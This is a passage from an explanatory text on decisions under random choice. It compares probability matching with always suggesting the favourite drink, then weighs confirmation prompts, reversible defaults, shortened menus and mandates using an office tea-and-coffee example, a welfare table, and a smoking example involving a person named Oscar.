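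Matching has no such advantage for one person whose current want is unknown. If the model suggests tea with probability q, it is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises steadily with q, so matching does worse than always suggesting tea, just as the imposed coin did. When the split is close, matching is only slightly worse. With a 51/49 split, it is right 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for always suggesting the favourite. The calculation is the same whether the person's choices vary from taste or error.

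If the person can reject a suggestion and ask again, a model that suggests tea first and coffee second needs 1.3 attempts on average (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) to suggest the drink they want. Matching needs two, though it is still better than always suggesting tea, because it will eventually suggest coffee. An even better option is to name both drinks in one answer and let the person choose. A restaurant that asks how many customers would like a vegan dish needs the percentages, and a model can state them.

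### Asking, defaults, short menus and mandates

Several measures fall between free choice and a mandate. The office could have the machine display "Did you want coffee?" before pouring it. It could make tea a *reversible default*, which the machine serves unless the person asks for something else. It could also shorten the menu by removing only drinks that hardly anyone wants.

To compare these, suppose that confirming a coffee, or asking for one instead of the default, costs Ruth 0.05 each time. Suppose also that Colin wrongly answers "yes" to 30% of the questions about coffee, and that he overrides the default by accident on 5% of mornings. For the short menu, imagine that the machine also sells cold water with milk, worth −2 on average, and that the office removes it. The logit rule then gives these changes per morning:

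| Measure | Loss if taste | Gain if error | Worth doing if w is below | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before pouring coffee | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.92 | People say yes without reading the question |
| Tea as a reversible default | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.93 | People leave the tea undrunk, or didn't know they could change it |
| Remove the milky water | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.72 | People ask for it back |
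| Remove the coffee | 0.357 | 0.254 | 0.42 | People buy coffee elsewhere on the mornings when they would have taken it |

The costs and slip rates are invented, but asking and defaults are likely to do better than either free choice or a mandate whenever a correction is easy to make. They give Colin most of the benefit of a mandate and burden Ruth very little, so they are worth trying even when the variation is probably taste.

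A confirmation question works best just before the drink arrives, when the person knows what they want. It also has to be rare enough that people keep reading it. If the machine asked Colin to confirm every drink, he would soon press "yes" from habit, and his second answer would no longer be an independent check on his first.

A default also provides evidence about the cause. If one extra press cut Ruth's share of coffee from 30% to 10%, the logit rule implies that the press would have to lower her utility by 1.35, more than the average difference between tea and coffee. Such a large fall suggests either that many of the coffees were slips or that people aren't noticing the option to change. Manski and Sheshinski describe a model by Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck that allows for the second possibility. People behave as if leaving the default made them worse off, but only part of that loss is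 real and the rest is a mistake. So a popular default isn't necessarily a good one, and the office should look at how much tea people pour away.

Whether to remove an option from a menu depends mainly on whether it is ever the best one for the person. Removing an option that is always the worst can only help someone who chooses by the logit rule with errors, and it does no harm to someone who never wants it. If the random variation reflects taste, removing options with a combined share s lowers welfare by −ln(1 − s), which is small when s is small. In reality, the loss can be large even when the share is low, because someone may take a headache tablet on 1% of days and need it badly on each of them.

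A mandate also ends the record of choices that could show it was wrong. Once the machine sells only tea, the office can't tell from its log whether people are content with tea or resigned to it. If the office still thinks a mandate may be right, it can remove the coffee for two weeks and see what people do. Ruth will walk to the café on about 30% of mornings if the walk is short enough, while Colin will stay at the machine and get the tea he wanted. Tom may start walking to the café too, and the office would have to ask him whether he was glad he went.

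The break-even calculation doesn't work for Oscar's smoking, because the adviser may know why he smokes without knowing whether his craving counts as part of his welfare. A restriction he chooses himself avoids some of that difficulty. At breakfast he could ask his friend not to offer him a cigarette that day, and renew or drop the request each morning, so that the friend enforces Oscar's own decision. The arrangement is failing if he buys his own packet on the way to work, or if he stops making the request and says at lunchtime that he doesn't miss it.
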